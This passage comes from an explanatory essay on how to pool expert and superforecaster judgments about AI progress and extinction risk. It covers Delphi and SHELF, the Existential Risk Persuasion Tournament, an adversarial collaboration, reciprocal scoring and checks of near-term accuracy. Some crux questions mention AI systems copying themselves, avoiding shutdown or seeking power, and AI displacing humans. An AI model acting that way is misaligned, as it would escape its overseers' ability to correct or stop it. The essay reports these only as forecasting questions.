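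If the skill doesn't carry over to long-range forecasts, selecting people by it can still do little statistical harm. Suppose an organiser keeps the best 2% of the 1,580 respondents to the December 2024 survey, or 32 people, and they turn out to be no better than the rest at long-range forecasts. If the respondents' errors had a correlation of 0.3, dropping the other 1,548 people would raise the typical error of the average by less than 4%. If the errors were fully independent, which is unlikely here, the typical error would be seven times as large as with all the respondents.

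Selection could do more harm by favouring one view of the future. The same trend drives most AI benchmarks, so ten benchmark questions are not ten separate tests. If progress were unexpectedly fast one year, all ten results could be above the ranges given by an otherwise sensible expert. Her calibration score would be less than one in a trillion, as if she had made ten independent mistakes instead of one. Nearly all the weight would go to people who expected rapid progress, and they probably also expect HLMI early, so one fast year would move the pooled date earlier. Organisers could reduce this problem by collecting answers over several years and including questions that depend on different trends, such as adoption, regulation, costs and the results of planned experiments. They should also publish the equal-weight result so that readers can see how much the weights changed the pooled date.

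Seniority is a poor substitute for testing experts' accuracy. Cooke writes in Resources magazine that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status. Weighting experts by seniority would also change little, since in the 2016 survey neither citation counts nor seniority predicted respondents' HLMI dates. Time spent on the subject is more strongly related to the answers. Counting only the 2023 respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines would raise the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment from 5% to 9%. That would be an improvement if thinking longer about the subject makes people more accurate, but not if the subject mainly attracts people who already fear AI.

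### Language models as panel members

A language model can answer thousands of seed questions in a day, so an organiser can measure its accuracy much more precisely than a busy professor's. The questions have to be about events that happened after the model's training data ends, because otherwise the answers may be in that data.

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared 12 language models with 925 human forecasters on 31 yes-or-no questions. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the models' median forecast and the human crowd's. In a second experiment, they showed two models the human median and let them revise their forecasts. The models' forecasts improved, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate. This suggests an organiser should collect a model's forecast separately before pooling it with the human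 ones.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), by Rohan Alur, Bradly Stadie and colleagues, provides stronger evidence for mixed panels. Their language-model system was less accurate than the prices on busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with those prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. A forecaster that is worse than the existing pool can therefore deserve some weight, as long as it makes different mistakes. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested forecasts decades ahead.

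On questions about the future of AI, models may make similar mistakes to researchers because they have learned from many of the same papers, surveys and blog posts. If a model's errors were as large as a typical researcher's and as correlated with everyone else's, adding it to the December 2024 survey would help no more than adding a 1,581st respondent. Asking the same model a hundred times would mostly repeat one opinion, so an organiser should average the answers and count them as one panel member. The companies that train the models also have a commercial interest in what people believe about AI, and their training can change how a model answers questions about its risks. An organiser could not tell whether this had happened from a model's good scores on elections and interest rates.

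## Letting experts discuss and revise

Weighting and averaging forecasts doesn't let experts learn from one another. If two people have each seen a different one of two coin flips, they can find out whether the coins match by talking, but no formula could work this out from their forecasts of a match. But in discussion, people can defer to whoever is most senior or talkative, stay close to the first number mentioned, or keep their doubts to themselves. Delphi, IDEA and SHELF are procedures for sharing evidence while limiting these effects.

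### Three procedures

In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire separately, and a coordinator calculates the median and quartiles of their answers. In the next round, every expert sees these figures and may revise. The coordinator usually asks experts whose answers fell outside the middle half to explain their reasoning, then shares their reasons anonymously. When the answers stop changing, or after an agreed number of rounds, the coordinator reports the last median. Because experts don't know who gave which answer, they have less reason to defer to rank and can change their minds without embarrassment.

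Dalkey and Helmer reported that in RAND's 1951 study, the seven experts' estimates of the number of bombs ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end. Nobody ever learned the right answer, so the study showed that the procedure can produce agreement, but not that the agreement was accurate.

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hanea and colleagues used it in the workshop on replicating social science. Participants first research the question and privately give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, with reasons. They then see a plot of everyone's estimates and discuss the differences. The group must also "consider the opposite" by looking for reasons why the event might or might not happen. Each person then gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organiser combines these with a formula, often the plain average. Participants don't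 have to agree, which removes some of the pressure to conform.

Asking for the bounds first is supposed to make people think harder about the best estimate. It is unclear what a range around a probability means for a unique event, and Hanea and colleagues say the benefit needs more research.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, ends with a group judgment. The experts read a shared file of evidence and practise giving probabilities. Each then privately writes down a plausible range, a median and quartiles for the quantity being estimated. A facilitator turns these into curves, shows them to the group, and leads a discussion of why they differ. The group must then agree on one distribution that represents what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The facilitator draws that curve,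 points out what it implies, such as a 5% chance of a value above some limit, and lets the group adjust it.

Imagining an observer allows experts to agree on a distribution without giving up their own opinions. It also lets the group give more weight to a well-supported argument, which an averaging formula cannot do. But the result depends on the facilitator's skill, and a single agreed curve can hide how much the experts still disagree.

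### Comparisons with simple averaging

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with averaging the answers of people who had no contact with each other. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary group meetings in five comparisons and less accurate in one, with two ties. But many participants were students answering factual questions, so the results may not apply to specialists forecasting their own field.

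Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2021) compared SHELF with equal weights and with Cooke's classical model, using doctors' judgments for a clinical trial. All three methods did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. But this was one small study, and another facilitator might have got a different result.

In the Good Judgment Project's experiments, putting forecasters into teams that shared information made them about 10% more accurate, according to *Research summary prediction polling*. A better formula for combining forecasts improved accuracy by 35% over an unweighted average, and the two gains were largely independent. The project's forecasters saw the outcomes of many questions within months and could learn which colleagues to listen to, but a panel forecasting human-level AI gets no such feedback.

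### When discussion helps and when it hurts

If everyone moves halfway toward the group's average, the average doesn't change. Only the spread shrinks, so the panel looks more certain without having become more accurate. Discussion improves the average when the people who are most wrong move furthest. For example, if two experts say 40 years, two say 80, and the truth is 40, their mean is 60. If only the two who said 80 move halfway to the mean, the new mean is 55.

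Discussion can also make the average less accurate even when it makes every expert more accurate. If ten experts' errors have a standard deviation of ten years and a correlation of 0.1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 4.4 years, by the formula given earlier for partly shared errors. Suppose a discussion reduces each expert's standard deviation to eight years but raises the correlation to 0.6, because the experts now rely on the same arguments. The standard deviation for their average then rises to 6.4 years.

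In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) paid 144 students to estimate facts such as population density and, in some conditions, showed them other people's answers before they revised. The estimates moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. But the students saw only numbers, so, like experts in a Delphi process that leaves out the reasons, they could not tell a well-informed answer from a guess.

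Even a good reason can be hard to convert into a probability. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey put the risk of human extinction from non-human causes by 2100 at 0.01%, until someone on his tournament team suggested that an alien invasion might count. The organisers confirmed that it did, and he raised his estimate to 2% (*Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, McCluskey, 2023). He would not have learned this from an average of forecasts. But the few participants who took the idea seriously hardly agreed on how to model it, so his new estimate was mostly his own guess.

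### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

McCluskey's tournament, the XPT, is the largest test of whether argument brings forecasts of human extinction closer together. Its organisers had a theoretical reason to change the usual format. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term events that indicate the long-run outcome are hard to find.

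The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. One later summary gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the question on extinction from AI. Some experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate, and others in existential risk generally. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, so the groups differed in more than their training.

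The exercise had 59 questions, and the organisers assigned each person at least 15 to concentrate on. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, they read another team's summary of its arguments and could revise their forecasts again.

Participants earned money for accuracy on questions that would be answered by 2030. For later events, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for coming close to the median forecast of other participants they have had no contact with. The organisers also gave prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better.

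Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to work on questions whose answers nobody can check for decades. McCluskey objected that it also rewards groupthink and discourages using evidence that is hard to explain. For example, a forecaster whose private knowledge justifies 5% but who expects the others to say 1% earns more by entering 1%. He added that the payments were so small that a sincere wish to be accurate, or dogmatism, could have mattered more.

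The organisers had expected the two groups to converge. Avital Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start on the questions that divided them most, such as extinction from AI by 2100. The final medians on that question were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reported that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. The groups differed least about nuclear war.

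The medians did come somewhat closer on AI. McCluskey notes that this happened even though the superforecasters became more sceptical, which moved them away from the experts. The experts must therefore have shifted even more towards scepticism. People who study existential risk in general showed no clear pattern.

On one narrower question, the cost of the computing used in the largest AI experiment, the AI experts' forecast fell from $10 billion to $180 million during the persuasion stages. For 2030, the participants most concerned about AI ended at $156 million and the sceptics at $100 million. By July 2023, seven years before that date, McCluskey had already seen an estimate of as much as $150 million for a single planned model. This suggests that the experts had been persuaded to accept a figure that was much too low.

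The arguing often went badly, so the failure to converge doesn't prove that argument is useless. Participants recalled waiting a week for replies to comments, hastily written notes and teammates who were little more than anonymous usernames. McCluskey thought that the three months of persuasion achieved little after the first two weeks, and that 59 questions were too many for people to give each enough attention. He would have concentrated on the few that mattered most, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

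Commenters on the institute's announcement also pointed to the dropout rates, 19% among superforecasters and 51% among experts, so part of any shift in the expert median could reflect who stayed. Because superforecasters outnumbered AI experts 88 to 27 on the question of extinction from AI, McCluskey suspected mild peer pressure against the experts' view.

Shared reading may have influenced participants' answers before the discussion began. The briefing material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%. A participant with no firm opinion could easily have started from 5%, in which case some of the people in the later discussion shared the same anchor.

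### Looking for the questions that divide people

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject, AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which people who disagreed about the risk worked together to find out why. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts, and were recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

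The risk was an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. All figures below are medians.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
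| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Even the small change at the top of the table had little to do with persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of the attention AI had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

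To find the best cruxes, the organisers measured how much the answer to each question would be expected to change a person's mind. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, Eve gives catastrophe a 3% chance and a serious cyberattack by 2030 a 15% chance. She would still put catastrophe at 3% after such an attack, so the question has no value as a crux for her, however much damage the attack might do.

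For a question that does matter, Rosenberg and colleagues make a comparison with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. They describe a concerned participant who starts at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. She would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. At present her expected log score is 0.562 (lower is better). Once she knew the answer, it would be

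0.2 × 0.232 + 0.8 × 0.608 = 0.533

The oracle would bring it to 0, so this question is worth 0.029/0.562, or about 5%, of what the oracle is worth. For a sceptic who starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%, the same calculation gives about 9%. At least half of each group had a question as informative as this, but it was seldom the same question. The concerned group mostly chose questions about research on keeping AI under control, while the sceptics chose questions about lethal technologies and about demonstrations of AI seeking power.

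A second measure was how much the answer to a question would be expected to narrow the disagreement between two opponents. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

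Such a small effect is less surprising than it looks, because an answer is expected to narrow a gap only if the two people disagree about how likely that answer is, or if their positions might cross. For example, a worried forecaster might put catastrophe at 35% if testers found the dangerous abilities and 10% if they did not, while a sceptic would say 4.2% and 0.2%. If the forecaster gives the discovery a 60% chance and the sceptic gives it 20%, their current estimates of catastrophe are 25% and 1%, a gap of 24 points. If we use 40% as a compromise chance of discovery, the expected gap after testing is 18.2 points. But if both had given the discovery a 40% chance, their estimates would have been 20% and 1.8%, already 18.2 points apart, and the answer would not be expected to narrow the gap. As Morris observes, experts and superforecasters in the XPT agreed on many of the short-term questions,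 so the answers could not show which group was right about 2100.

The sources of the groups' disagreement were harder to test. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after more intelligent ones arrived. Another of the most informative questions for both groups was whether the participants' peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change of mind among trusted people would signal new evidence. Being influenced by peers in this way also means that a mistake could spread through a whole group.

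They could not say why the sceptics expected centuries to pass between AI that outperforms people at most work and AI that displaces them, or how much personality contributed. It is also unclear whether the group that proves more accurate about 2030 should be trusted about 2100. Experts on other subjects can also be slow to change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such collaborations and found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

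### Pooling people who still disagree

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same probabilities, and who know each other's current ones, cannot go on disagreeing, because each would treat the other's opinion as evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* warns that the assumption of identical starting points is doubtful in practice. The participants in the 2023 study knew one another's probabilities and had discussed their reasons for weeks, so their remaining disagreement probably came from different starting points or from low confidence in the other side's judgment.

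Averaging experts' probabilities before they talk can combine evidence that different experts hold. After discussion they share most of that evidence, so the average is mainly a compromise between their ways of reasoning. This later average should need little or no extremizing, like the averages of superforecaster teams.

If all 22 participants had given their group's final median, the ordinary mean would have been 10.1% and the geometric mean of odds 1.7%. Neither is close to what either group believed. The mean also depends on the organisers' decision to invite equal numbers. With 16 sceptics and six concerned participants, it would be 5.5%. The median is even more sensitive to the group sizes. Replacing one sceptic with one concerned participant would raise it from 10.1% to 20%, and replacing one concerned participant with a sceptic would lower it to 0.12%.

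SHELF would face the same difficulty, because the group would have to decide whether an impartial observer starts from the slow pace of history or from the fate of less intelligent species. A planner learns more from the two medians, published side by side with the reasons for each, than from any single figure. For some decisions, the planner may not need to choose between them. One of the sceptics argued that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying calls for the same policy as a 25% chance, since both are far too high.

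## Checking the forecasts

Superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed about the rest of the century at the end of the XPT, but they had also forecast events due within a few years. Comparing those forecasts with what happened is the most direct test of whose judgment is better. For events decades away, organisers have to rely on indirect tests.

### The tournament's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released in September 2025, covers 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. The institute now counts 172 questions in the tournament instead of 59, presumably because many of the 59 asked about several dates.

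Four of the resolved questions were about tests of AI ability: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
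|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four came from the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to a single test. Counted as one test of average strength, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1.

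The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their better record on AI may come from knowing more about AI, or from a tendency among specialists to expect their own field to advance quickly.

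Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, and only about 3% of participants would score lower than that.

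Individual participants did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, but the median did not beat the trend rule, and the evidence that it beat the no-change rule was weak. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. A no-change rule does well on such questions until something changes, so its success is little evidence of how it would perform in a period of upheaval.

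The institute also looked for a link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about catastrophes by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, so selecting the most accurate participants would not favour either side of the argument about long-run risk. The institute could still have missed a real link, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly. If skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores and luck for the rest, and the true correlation between skill and risk estimates was 0.3, the correlation between scores and risk estimates would be 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. With 169 people, the institute would detect a correlation of that size only about half the time.

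The next large set of answers is due in 2030. For one question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which would hardly help to decide between the two groups.

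### Forecasts a year or so ahead

The newsletter AI Digest surveyed 421 people on where AI would stand at the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through social media and its own mailing list. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

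| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
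| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but the starting figures make them look better than they were. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, so respondents who knew about it had less than half of the total increase left to predict. The starting figure for revenue made that forecast look worse than it was, because it relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' true rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even from that starting figure, the forecast would have been too low, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion, and it grew by a factor of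 4.8.

Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped that category from its ratings.

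People who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate. One possible reason, according to Epoch AI, is that someone may expect HLMI to take decades because they think high benchmark scores are a poor guide to performance on real work, not because they expect the scores to rise slowly. A year of benchmark results cannot show whether that person is right.

LEAP's experts, who are generally more senior, have been further off on at least one benchmark. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially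 underestimating progress. A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems at the time. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the best four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The forecast was too low, but it is hard to say by how much, because five out of 15 is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from 15% to 58%.

The next check came from LEAP's spring 2026 question about the longest software task that a model could complete 80% of the time. The median expert forecast a rise from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implied a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters'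 medians, with more than seven months to go. It had also passed the public's median of 3 hours. The experts' median would be exactly right only if the record grew by just another 10% by the end of December.

A clearly worded question can still miss what people care about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this because the models had already been released. Forecasters who had expected a government to step in soon were right that one was willing to act, but they have not yet received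 credit for it.

### The record of the AI Impacts milestones

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 narrower tasks would become feasible. The pooled forecasts gave all but six at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. These forecasts are harder to check than forecasts of benchmark scores, because "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could implement the task in less than a year if it chose to. If a system first performs a task in July 2025, the task may already have been feasible in mid-2024. A task that no system has performed may also be feasible, since perhaps no lab has tried it.

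Respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to fine-tune an open-source language model on its own by 2028. By the end of 2025, the best model had passed the human expert level on RE-Bench, which includes a problem about fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model. That suggests the milestone came early, but each RE-Bench problem comes with working code to improve, and the final score covered only five of the seven problems.

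They gave AI the same chance of building a payment processing website from scratch by 2028. By May 2026 a model could usually complete software tasks that take an expert three hours. A programmer might build a demonstration site in that time, so the forecast looks too cautious if that is the kind of site meant. A site that a bank would trust with customers' money takes far longer to build, and for that the forecast looks about right.

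Respondents also forecast when AI would win the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. Their pooled date fell within about a dozen years of the survey. The Olympiad result of July 2025 is related evidence, but the Olympiad is for school pupils and awards gold medals to many contestants, while winning the Putnam requires outscoring every other contestant.

Not all the evidence suggests that researchers underestimate the pace of progress. For 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates, which could mean that researchers had come to see the earlier forecasts as too optimistic. The method may explain part of this shift. Grace and colleagues kept all the old tasks in the survey, whether or not they thought machines could already do them, and their fitted curves start on the day of the survey, so the 50% date is always in the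 future. For example, if respondents in 2016 had given a task an even chance by 2021, the 2022 survey would produce a later date even if machines had mastered the task by then.

This cannot explain why forecasts changed for jobs that are still far from automation. Forecasts for surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople also moved later after 2016, while the forecast for AI researchers moved earlier. An organiser who made every date earlier to correct for the recent benchmark surprises could make the forecasts for physical jobs worse.

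Another question from 2023 asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, and 61% of respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely. If researchers still disagree in 2028 about whether a system's explanation of its choices is true, they will also disagree about who forecast correctly.

### Checks that need no outcome

An organiser can check a person's answers for contradictions before the outcomes are known. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) asked 1,479 people for ranges and excluded 72 who gave values in an impossible order on two or more questions, such as a 25th percentile above the 50th. A forecast can also contradict known limits. Some AI Digest respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which is about the highest possible average according to Epoch AI's calculations.

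Contradictions of this kind always reduce accuracy. Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance by 2040 but a 5% chance by 2050. Changing both answers to 7.5% lowers the total squared error whatever happens. If the event never occurs, the total falls from 0.0125 to 0.0113. If it occurs in the 2040s, the total falls from 0.913 to 0.861, and if it occurs before 2040, from 1.7125 to 1.7113.

Another way to check forecasts is to look at how they change over time. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. If she expects her estimate to rise by next year, she should raise it now. A panel whose estimates keep moving in the same direction may be reacting too slowly to the evidence.

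In spring 2026 LEAP repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040. Answers were on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A single rise may be a sensible response to news. Even three moves in a row would all be in the same direction a quarter of the time if rises and falls were equally likely.

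Coherence is a low standard, because someone who answers 0% to every question about disasters never contradicts himself. He has no reason to think harder unless somebody rewards him for accuracy.

### Paying people to predict one another

For questions that will not resolve for decades, the XPT relied on reciprocal scoring. In the version that Karger and colleagues recommend, organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams, and each forecaster's prize depends on how close she comes to the other team's median. She cannot see the other team's work. If she believes its members are well informed and working hard, she can best predict their median by estimating the true answer herself.

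The incentive does not guarantee this result. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three give the same answer, whichever it is, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

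The paper also has a mathematical model. In it, a forecaster loses *α*(*f* − *θ*)² when her forecast *f* is far from the truth *θ*, and *π*(*f* − *m*)² when it is far from the average *m* of everyone's forecasts. Her best forecast is

*f* = [*α* × (her estimate of *θ*) + *π* × (her estimate of *m*)] / (*α* + *π*)

If all the experts have done their own unbiased research and know nothing else, a forecaster expects their average forecast to equal the truth. Her estimates of the two are then the same, so she reports what she believes.

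The result changes if all the forecasters have also seen the same published figure. Suppose a well-known survey gives 2060 as the date of some technology, and a forecaster's own research, which she considers equally reliable, points to 2040. Her honest estimate is 2050. The others have seen the survey but not her research, so she expects their average to be later than 2050. If she and the others care equally about the truth and the prize, she will report about 2053, according to the formula. If they care only about the prize, they can all report 2060, in which case the prize rewards them for repeating the survey. This could have happened in the XPT, where the briefing on AI listed several earlier estimates of 5%.

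Karger and colleagues propose using large teams to address the problem of private knowledge. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the whole team has a 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, chance of missing it. Each forecaster can then assume that the other team knows what she knows. This works less well for rare knowledge. If each member's chance is one in a thousand, the team will miss the article 95% of the time. Karger and colleagues also recommend keeping membership anonymous or using more than two teams, to prevent friends on opposite teams from coordinating their answers.

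In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions about the end of that month, including the weather, oil prices and Covid-19 cases. After exclusions, 1,284 people took part. One group competed for $100 prizes by trying to be accurate, and another by trying to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win the same prizes by lottery. Everyone gave five values for each quantity, ranging from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The table shows each group's median error, measured against the lottery group's average, so lower numbers are better.

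| Group | Error of middle estimates | Error of all five values |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters did as well on the middle estimates as people who tried to be accurate, and clearly better than people with no incentive. They did slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group when all five values were scored. That score adds up the squared distance of each value from the outcome, so it favours narrow ranges, and someone who enters the same correct number five times gets a perfect score. It therefore cannot show which group described its uncertainty better.

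This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but the experiment differed from a long-run tournament. Participants tried to match superforecasters who had their own prize for predicting real outcomes, so the forecasts they were matching were tied to real events. When two teams forecast the year 2100, each is rewarded for predicting the other's answers, and the outcome won't be known in time to correct either team.

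A second study was closer to that situation. Two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted American deaths from Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how many there would be if the government immediately adopted various policies. Specifying immediate adoption mattered because a forecaster might otherwise expect more deaths in a future with a mask mandate simply because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues report that the teams converged on recommendations that look sound in hindsight. Because the forecasters were paid to agree, their convergence alone is weak evidence for the method, and the case for it depends on whether the recommendations were in fact sound.

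Some organisers may have to wait decades to check their forecasts. In 2022 and 2023, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analysed forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*). Such checks are possible only if someone keeps the original forecasts and the questions are still clear a generation later.

### Letting a future panel decide

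LEAP asks its panelists to forecast a vote on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, because people may never agree on a test for it. In spring 2026 they gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expect this to happen, if it does. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

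The median expert gave an 80% chance of such a vote. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. These years assume that the vote happens, so "experts expect AGI in 2050" would be a misleading summary. Multiplying the experts' probabilities for each year by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. This is a rough calculation because the medians may come from different people.

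A vote makes it possible to score a question that has no objective test, but people are then forecasting the panel's decision rather than the arrival of AGI itself. The panel could take years to recognise AGI after it arrives, or could declare it too early. By 2050 most of the members will be different people, and the organisers who choose them may be different too.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

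In late 2025 there was a public argument over the difference between forecasting an event and forecasting a vote about it. LEAP had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of its panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

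Yarrow Bouchard noticed the mistake, and the pseudonymous writer titotal worked out its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. LEAP asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" progress. A footnote instead described the question as how likely "rapid" was to be the panel's most common answer, and the main text reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress itself.

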